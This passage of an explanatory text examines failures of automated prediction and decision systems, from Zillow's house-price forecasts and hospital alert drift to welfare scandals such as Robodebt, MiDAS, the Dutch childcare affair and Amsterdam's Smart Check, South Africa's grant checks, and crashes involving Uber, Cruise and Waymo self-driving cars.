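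A later project used far more data. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues described life2vec, a model they had trained on detailed health, job and income records for millions of people in Danish national registers. It predicted which adults would die within four years better than the older methods they compared it with. This partly supports the objection, since richer data and a newer method helped. But death is a different kind of outcome from a teenager's grades, and health records often contain direct warnings of it.

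The Challenge shows that thousands of survey answers and a capable method don't guarantee a useful forecast, though it doesn't prove that lives are unpredictable in principle. An organisation that claims to predict such outcomes should show how much its predictions improve on those of a simple formula with four variables.

### Zillow's houses

Zillow, a US property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars relying on forecasts of house prices, even though prices are easier to measure than lives and the data are plentiful. Its Zillow Offers business, which began in 2018, bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them a few months later. To decide how much to offer, Zillow had to predict each home's resale price.

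In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes and blamed a backlog of repairs and a shortage of workers. On November 2 it announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the company couldn't forecast prices accurately enough to make the business safe. According to Zillow, its forecasts had been too high at some points in the pandemic and too low at others, by more than its models had allowed for.

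When a company buys thousands of homes, its pricing model's errors on individual homes, such as overvaluing one kitchen and undervaluing another, tend to cancel out. But if the model forecasts that prices will keep rising and they level off, it overvalues nearly every home at once. The delay before resale made this problem worse for Zillow, which kept buying homes while it waited to learn how its earlier forecasts had turned out. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought more than 9,000 homes and sold only about 3,000.

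Outsiders suspected causes that Zillow's explanation left out. Some pointed out that sellers know things about a house that no database records, such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour. Suppose a model's offers are $10,000 too high for half of all homes and $10,000 too low for the rest. The offers are right on average, but if owners know what their homes are worth and accept only the high ones, the company overpays for every home it buys.

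The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had also raised offers above the model's figures to buy more homes. If so, some of the losses came from a decision to grow. Opendoor, a rival that used similar methods, kept buying in 2021, which suggests that Zillow's own choices mattered. But Opendoor lost heavily the next year when the housing market weakened, so the risk wasn't unique to Zillow. The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much the forecasts, the sellers and the managers each contributed to the losses.

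### Why a high probability can mislead

A user might hope that a model would at least report low confidence when a case is unfamiliar. Most models have no built-in way to do that. Consider a logistic regression with a single input x, a blood test result, and this formula:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − x))

Suppose every patient in the training data had a result between 1 and 4. The formula gives a risk of about 5% for a result of 1 and 50% for a result of 4. For a new patient with a result of 10, it gives 99.8%. That figure comes from extending the formula's curve far beyond the data. The patient might be dying, or the laboratory might have reported the result in different units.

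Other methods fail in different ways. A model built from decision trees, like Epic's second version, sorts patients by cut-offs, so it might group a result of 10 with a result of 4 and return a familiar, moderate score. An image classifier with two categories must divide 100% of the probability between them, even when the picture shows something else.

Good calibration in past tests doesn't ensure good calibration on new kinds of cases, because it describes averages over cases like those in the test. Designers can compare each new case with the training data, or train several models and look for disagreement, and have the system defer unusual cases to a person. But these checks work best when the inputs look unusual. A patient with a new virus may have the same pulse and temperature as other feverish patients, and several models trained on the same old records can all assign high probability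 to the wrong diagnosis.

### Watching for change and learning from it

Patel and colleagues recommend that a hospital first run a model silently, so that staff can compare its scores with patients' outcomes before anyone acts on the scores. Staff can find a bad threshold or a missing blood count this way at little risk. Hospitals also need to keep monitoring the model once the alerts are live, because a silent trial can't detect changes that come later.

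Staff can immediately track some warning signs, such as how often an input is missing and how many alerts go out. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts rose from 9% in the week of the first COVID case to 11% the next week and 15% the week after. Michigan paused its alerts only in the fourth week, after nurses complained. A daily count could have prompted an earlier review, but it would not have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong. Checking that requires comparing predictions with outcomes, which takes hours or days for sepsis, months for a house sale and years for a child's schooling.

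When the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, retraining on recent cases can correct the model, but only if there are enough of them. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for adjusting its second sepsis model. A small hospital might need years to collect that many, and by then the oldest could be out of date. During a sudden change, it may be safer to switch the system off and return to an earlier routine, if staff still know how to follow it.

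A system that works can also distort the data used to train its replacement. Imagine 100 patients with a 20% risk of deteriorating, at a hospital that sends alerts when the risk is above 8%. Without help, 20 would deteriorate. Nurses respond to the alerts and prevent 15 of those cases, so the records show only five. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk at 5% and sends no alerts for the next 100 such patients, and 20 of them deteriorate. To avoid this, the hospital has to record which patients had alerts and how staff responded, and then estimate what would have happened without the alerts.

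## What happened when automated systems judged people in need?

Hospitals often discover faulty alerts because nurses see the patients. Benefit agencies mostly see paperwork, and several pursued people for years over debts or fraud that didn't exist. Software contributed to each of these scandals, but two of the worst involved no learning from data.

### Robodebt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's income records usually cover a whole year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's overview of the official inquiry, explains that in 2015 the government began comparing the two sets of records to recover overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme became known as Robodebt.

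If the tax office's figure was higher than the income a person had reported, the agency asked the person to explain. When it got no reply, or no fortnightly details, the software assumed that the person had earned the same amount in every fortnight. For someone whose employer had reported a full year's work, that meant:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. The formula spreads her annual income of $26,000 evenly across the year, which gives $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. This reduces her calculated entitlement from $500 to $50. Over 13 fortnights, that creates a debt of $5,850, although she reported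 everything honestly.

The formula is harmless for people with steady earnings but fails for people who move in and out of work, who make up a large share of benefit claimants. The formula was a fixed rule, so better training data couldn't have improved it.

Before Robodebt, staff often asked an employer for payroll records when the figures disagreed. The online phase, which began in 2016, left that work to the recipient. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase. The agency sent out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. To show they did not owe the money, people had to find payslips from jobs they had left up to six years earlier.

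Jenkins (2021), in *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected A$751 million of this from 381,000 of those people, according to HRCareer's *Judge brands Robodebt "shame"*. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

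The law already required evidence of a debt, which an average didn't provide. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that a tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases while the scheme was running. The agency generally didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped one person but didn't change the scheme. The royal commission also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017.

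The commission thought that removing people was "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Someone who phoned the employer would have exposed many of the false debts. But an official told to average income will make the same mistake as the software, though more slowly. Services Australia, which now runs these payments, lists a manual phase among the scheme's early versions, and staff used averaging then too.

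The scheme ended because of a test case. Deanna Amato challenged a debt based on averaging in the Federal Court, with help from legal aid lawyers. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded the case. It later refunded the money it had collected, and in 2021 it settled a class action for A$112 million.

Evidence from the Royal Commission then led the claimants to reopen that settlement. The court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, an average of A$3,800 each. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) includes the heading "Ministerial incompetence".

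The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several are about software, such as publishing the rules behind automated decisions and creating a body to audit them. Many more are about people, including listening to frontline staff, stating in budget proposals whether a plan needs a change in the law, and publishing tribunal decisions that raise important legal points.

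### MiDAS

Michigan had already made a similar mistake with harsher consequences. In October 2013, its unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), partly to find dishonest benefit claims. The system compared claimants' answers with employers' records and applied fixed rules to any differences.

One rule spread a worker's wages evenly over three months. Someone who earned $7,800 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would seem to have earned $600 in each of the 13 weeks, including those on benefits. Other cases began with what could be an honest disagreement about why a job had ended.

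The agency then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped using once the benefits ended. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case.

People flagged by Robodebt were asked to repay money, but those flagged by MiDAS were also accused of fraud, which carried a penalty under Michigan law of up to four times the overpayment. Someone wrongly accused of a $2,000 overpayment could therefore be billed $10,000, plus interest. To collect, the state took part of people's wages and seized their tax refunds, and some people went bankrupt.

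The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants had sued in federal court. A later state review found these error rates:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | About 40,200 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | About 22,600 | 44% |

The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But a 44% error rate is terrible for accusations of fraud, and it shows that having an employee somewhere in the process wasn't enough. The table implies roughly 44,000 false findings, close to the 40,000 people mentioned in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

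Michigan's software treated a discrepancy as proof of intent, the law set a ruinous penalty for that finding, and managers let the system run for 22 months despite claimants' complaints. The state eventually dealt with all three failures. It refunded about $21 million, and a 2017 law reduced the penalties and barred the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer had detected a discrepancy. An employee now has to examine the facts independently. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

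### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority did use a learned decision system, but the model caused less of the damage than many short accounts suggest.

Parents in the Netherlands can get an allowance that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks the details later. In 2013 news broke that gangs had exploited this arrangement to claim benefits for Bulgarians who didn't live in the Netherlands, and politicians demanded a crackdown. From 2013 to 2019, the authority used a risk classification model to decide which applications staff should check by hand.

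The model described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) learned from past applications that the authority had labelled correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a score between 0 and 1. Its inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but got no explanation of the scores, and so had little basis for judging them beyond a suspicion that something was wrong.

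In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Nationality does not affect a parent's entitlement to the allowance, provided the parent lives in the Netherlands legally. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The treatment of parents after selection was much worse. If parents couldn't document part of their costs, or hadn't paid all of their own contribution, the authority took back the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to show a payment of €500 had to repay all of it. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, so those parents couldn't get an affordable repayment plan.

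The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could reduce the amount. Parliament hadn't changed the relevant law in the meantime, so the harshness came from both the text and how officials and judges had read it.

Many victims got into trouble regardless of their risk score. In 2014 a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. People chose these families, so an accurate model that didn't use nationality wouldn't have protected them. It also wouldn't have protected anyone else who had to repay a year's allowance over a missing receipt.

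Officials were warned in 2017, when the National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case and Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and her memo wasn't made public until 2020. By then a lawyer for some of the families, journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and two persistent members of parliament had exposed much of the affair.

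In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. According to the Pulitzer Center, nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government promised each victim at least €30,000, but deciding who qualified took years, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

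### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam's officials knew this history when they began designing a system called Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers already sent suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a higher share of cases, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to pay back the excess.

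The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks.

*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in a public register of algorithms, describes three steps that people then carried out. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated, and a third made the decision. Staff also had training to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

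#### The bias that moved

The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
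| Share of flagged applicants whom the model flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the second measure and everyone else worse on the other three. As with the COMPAS scores, someone had to choose between the measures, and the city chose the third because it wanted every group to face the same burden of needless investigations. By that standard, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% worse off, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged.

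The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave extra weight to Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. When it tested the new version on the same kind of data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown, although nobody had intended to change it.

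Amsterdam also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's bias.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

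#### What the pilot found

The live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The model flagged more people for investigation than before and was no better at finding cases that warranted it. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants.

The excess of investigations has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Assume that half of the training cases and 7% of new applications really deserve a closer look, and that the inputs are equally informative in both groups. A score of 0.56 means odds of 56 to 44 in the training data. Among the new applications, those odds shrink by a factor of 7/93:

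(56/44) × (7/93) ≈ 0.096

Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so a threshold that seemed to mean "more likely than not" may have flagged people with only about that chance of having a serious problem. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and notes that the city could easily have raised it.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Even if the model treated men and women equally, a difference of 18 or more in either direction would occur about 15% of the time. The true counts may differ, but the example shows that a pilot of this size can establish little about any one group.

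Accounts also conflict about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as Smart Check during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The city's register entry fits the Lighthouse account. If that account is right, the city could learn from the pilot that Smart Check was disappointing, but not whether it was fairer than the caseworkers would have been that summer.

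#### Failure or safeguard?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to keep testing for about another year, although he accepted that the city couldn't "definitely" rule out discrimination.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks the project was a fundamentally bad idea, even though the city used every recommended tool. In his view, the city should not have been judging people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. He also warned before the pilot that correcting for one characteristic could leave biases against people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

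Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects to how it ended. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, similarly asks why people should be held to a lower standard than software. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council rebuts the suggestion that critics ignored this bias, pointing out that her group had always called the existing process discriminatory too.

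The pilot worked as a safeguard. After months instead of years, it exposed a problem that the earlier tests and expert approvals had missed. If Amsterdam had relied on its bias report and introduced the model without a pilot, the report would have given everyone false confidence. But the pilot also burdened the people investigated during it because, unlike the earlier tests, its checks had consequences for them.

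It was reasonable for the city to stop, given what it knew, but not to keep the old process without fixing it. De Zwart's objection doesn't depend on the results, because even a perfectly balanced Smart Check would have treated new applicants as suspects. He suggests that the city use an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but don't apply.

In November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was running a live test of a model that helps select claims for staff to review under Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An internal analysis that the department released in 2024 had found that an earlier model selected people unevenly by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that a person always made the final decision. Amsterdam also had that safeguard, but it didn't prevent needless investigations.

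### A grant that people couldn't argue for

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 with almost no income. The government introduced it in May 2020 because of the pandemic. From April 2022, people could apply only online. Software checked their details against government databases and checked the money entering their bank accounts. If the two sources disagreed, the bank check prevailed. The software applied fixed rules, including an income limit that has been R624 a month since August 2022.

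A loan from a cousin, or cash held for a neighbour, counted as income because a bank balance doesn't show why money arrived. Applicants could appeal only online and couldn't submit new evidence, so someone whom an outdated database listed as employed had no way to prove they were out of work.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa found several of these rules unconstitutional. Judge Leonard Twala accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud, but held that it must not use them to reduce the number of eligible people for budget reasons. He ruled that income means regular earnings from work or investments, and that people must be able to apply at an office. The government's lawyers conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

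The judgment records that applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April 2022, while approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes a drastic fall in successful applicants to the new digital process, but this is only part of the explanation because the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that month.

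The share of applications that succeeded was 69% in both months, so most of the immediate fall came from people who didn't apply under the new rules. The software may still have become stricter, since the people who kept applying may have been poorer than those who gave up. But an audit that measured only how accurately the system judged applications would have missed the millions of people who had dropped out.

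Nobody has a firm figure for wrongful refusals. The claimants cited a 2021 research report's estimate that 35% of eligible people were missing out because of old data, but it relied on discussions with officials and predates the 2022 rules. At the appeal hearing in August 2026, the claimants put the database error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals failed, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. No court has adopted these figures as findings.

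The government told the appeal judges that about 15 million people were on the system and that human processing would bring "administrative paralysis", as Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa*. The government's lawyer acknowledged that old data could wrongly exclude people but said they could appeal and correct it. The Treasury estimated that the changes would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone couldn't get help at an office.

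Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not given its judgment on 25 November 2026, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant. Even if the government loses on every point, the dispute over money will continue, because the budget is too small to cover everyone in need, however accurate the eligibility checks are. The High Court noted that the government accepted that 18.3 million people had too little to live on, yet budgeted for 10.5 million.

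### nH Predict and the meaning of an appeal

The claims about nH Predict remain allegations. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home, by comparing the patient with records of earlier ones. It came from naviHealth, which the US insurer UnitedHealth acquired in 2020. Families of patients sued in 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the predictions to cut off payment for care that doctors considered necessary, and that managers pressed staff to keep stays close to the predicted length.

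UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue, without deciding whether they are true.

Separately from the lawsuit, a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee found that the insurer refused 10.9% of requests for this type of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase is consistent with the allegations, but the figures don't show how much of it was due to nH Predict or how many refusals were wrong.

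The complaint claims an error rate of over 90%, based on how often patients won when they appealed, but it also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be far below 90%. Even then, the wrong refusals that nobody challenged could far outnumber those that patients overturned. If 10% of refusals were wrong, for example, 1,000 refusals would include 100 mistakes but lead to only about two appeals.

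Nearly all appeals in South Africa reportedly fail, but when an appeal panel can look only at the evidence that led to the refusal, it will usually reach the same result. An appeal success rate of 90% or a failure rate of 99% doesn't measure how accurate the first decisions were. To measure accuracy, an agency has to investigate a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones.

### Who had to prove it, and who could stop it

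| Case | Who had to produce the evidence | How long the practice lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The recipient, from old payslips | July 2015 to November 2019 | A test case in court |
| MiDAS, fully automatic findings | The claimant, within ten days | October 2013 to August 2015 | The agency, after a lawsuit |
| Dutch affair | The parent, for the whole year | Years, until 2019 | Press, parliament and a change of course by the court |
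| Smart Check | The city, through an investigation | A few months of live use | The responsible official |
| South African grant | The applicant, with no new evidence on appeal | Since April 2022 | Appeal undecided |

Putting the burden of proof on the recipient makes false accusations cheap for an agency. Suppose a correct debt notice recovers $1,000, and a false one costs the agency $10 in postage and staff time. If the agency counts only its own costs, sending a notice pays whenever the chance of a real debt is above 10/(10 + 1,000), or about 1%. If it also counts $500 of harm to a person who owes nothing, the threshold rises to 510/(510 + 1,000), or about 34%. An agency that has to gather the evidence itself pays some of that cost, so it has a reason to be more careful before it accuses anyone.

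The problem is worse when recipients can't respond, because the agency may take their silence as agreement. Silence could lead to a finding of fraud in Michigan, and in Australia it led to a debt calculated from averaged income. Both agencies could then count the result as a success, since their records showed a debt that nobody had disputed. A model trained on those records would have learned to identify people who don't answer letters.

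In all five cases, somebody had the formal power to stop the system early. Australian ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time, and the Dutch tax authority could have acted on its own lawyer's memo. The people who knew most about the errors, such as frontline staff, tribunal members and recipients, could correct individual cases at best. In Amsterdam, Groot Wassink had the power to stop the system and also received results that the city had collected to find out whether it was failing. But the city's Participation Council, which could only advise, had asked the city to stop 20 months before he did.

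## What happens when a system that acts fast meets a situation nobody planned for?

Amsterdam could take months to decide whether to stop Smart Check, because its scores had no effect until someone acted on them. When software drives a car, its errors immediately affect how the car moves, and a supervisor may have only a second or two to respond. Rare situations also matter more, because a car that handles a million ordinary junctions well can still kill someone at an unusual one.

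### Six seconds in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

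| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
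| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. It used an object's past positions to predict where the object would go, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, either standing still or travelling along the next lane, while she walked towards the car's path.

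The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who intend to cross away from a crosswalk, though they could have foreseen this. Uber trained its safety drivers to expect it, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Uber had added the one-second pause because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to handle emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though braking hard would have made the impact slower and less likely to kill.

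Volvo had built the car with a simpler emergency braking system. Uber's software switched this off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and their brake commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British track test with a dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down a lot.

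The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video, and that Uber had cut its crews to one safety driver per car less than five months earlier. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that develops when automation usually works.

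An attentive driver would probably have had time to act. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which it would cover in v/(2a) seconds if it didn't brake. Adding the driver's reaction time r gives:

warning needed = r + v/(2a)

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, or 19.7 metres per second, and Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. The second term is therefore 1.4 seconds. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the total is 2.9 seconds. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber relied on the driver as the main protection against a crash, but the warning it designed sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to use.

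### The Cruise car that moved again

By October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was running cars in San Francisco with no safety driver. On October 2 a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the signal and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what the Cruise car did next from two reports the company commissioned.

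The car braked but hit the woman at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, but she survived.

The software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over out of traffic. That is sensible when another car has scraped a door. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. The car stopped early only because a wheel slipping against her body triggered a fault mode. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

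The car's fast reactions didn't make up for its poor anticipation. It predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that could meet, but its software didn't account for a collision between them. It also didn't brake as soon as she entered its lane, though doing so would have avoided hitting her. Cruise's technical consultants argued that a person could not have reacted that quickly. Koopman criticises them for switching between standards of comparison, and notes that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in this type of situation. The consultants did acknowledge that an attentive driver would have investigated the impact before driving on.

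Cruise (2024) released a law firm's report that describes this as the company's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. In recall papers filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, Cruise estimated that the same fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such collisions happen at random, the chance of having none in five million miles is:

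e^(−5/10) ≈ 61% at one per 10 million miles

e^(−5/100) ≈ 95% at one per 100 million miles

A company whose software had this fault would probably have a clean record after five million miles, and would discover the problem only as its fleet grew. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

Regulators have to learn from such rare events, but Cruise made that harder. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed state and federal regulators the next day, yet nobody mentioned it in those meetings. Staff relied on a video to show it, and poor internet connections disrupted the playback. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The law firm found bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no proof that the company intended to deceive them.

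### Safer on average, with a weakness at roadworks

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a much longer record. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports the company's comparison with human drivers over 271 million driverless miles. Waymo counted 841 fewer injury crashes than it would expect from people driving the same distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 expected for human drivers.

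The company chose the method, but an independent study supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower for Waymo. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

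Waymo's cars have had repeated trouble with construction zones. In June 2026 the company recalled the software in nearly 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in construction zones during April and May, and kept the cars off freeways until it had a fix (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). In November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to drive around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

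California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11 after finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company says there were no collisions or injuries (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). One of Waymo's two safety recalls still had no fix at the end of November (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

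A good average and a serious weakness can easily coexist, because unusual scenes make up so few of the miles. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Type of scene | Share of miles | Injury crashes per million miles, people | Injury crashes per million miles, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Unusual | 0.1% | 4 | 40 |
| All | 100% | 4 | 0.64 |

The software is ten times as dangerous as human drivers in unusual scenes, but its overall rate of harm is 84% lower than theirs. Passengers and most other road users are much safer, while road workers behind the cones are in more danger. If roadworks become more common, the overall rate will rise even if the software stays the same, which is a form of distribution shift.

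The November incidents don't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at roadworks. That would require knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly and how often people make the same mistake. But three cars entering one closure suggests that Waymo's cars are more prone than human drivers to repeating each other's mistakes. They all run much the same software, so a scene that causes one to fail may cause the next to fail too. One good fix can also improve every car, although Waymo's earlier fix evidently wasn't enough.

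California's decision to restrict freeway driving instead of the whole service makes sense given this evidence. If people replaced Waymo trips with human-driven ones, the company's figures imply about three more injury crashes per million miles. Restricting only freeway driving, where the cars are failing, keeps most of that safety benefit.

### What remote staff can do

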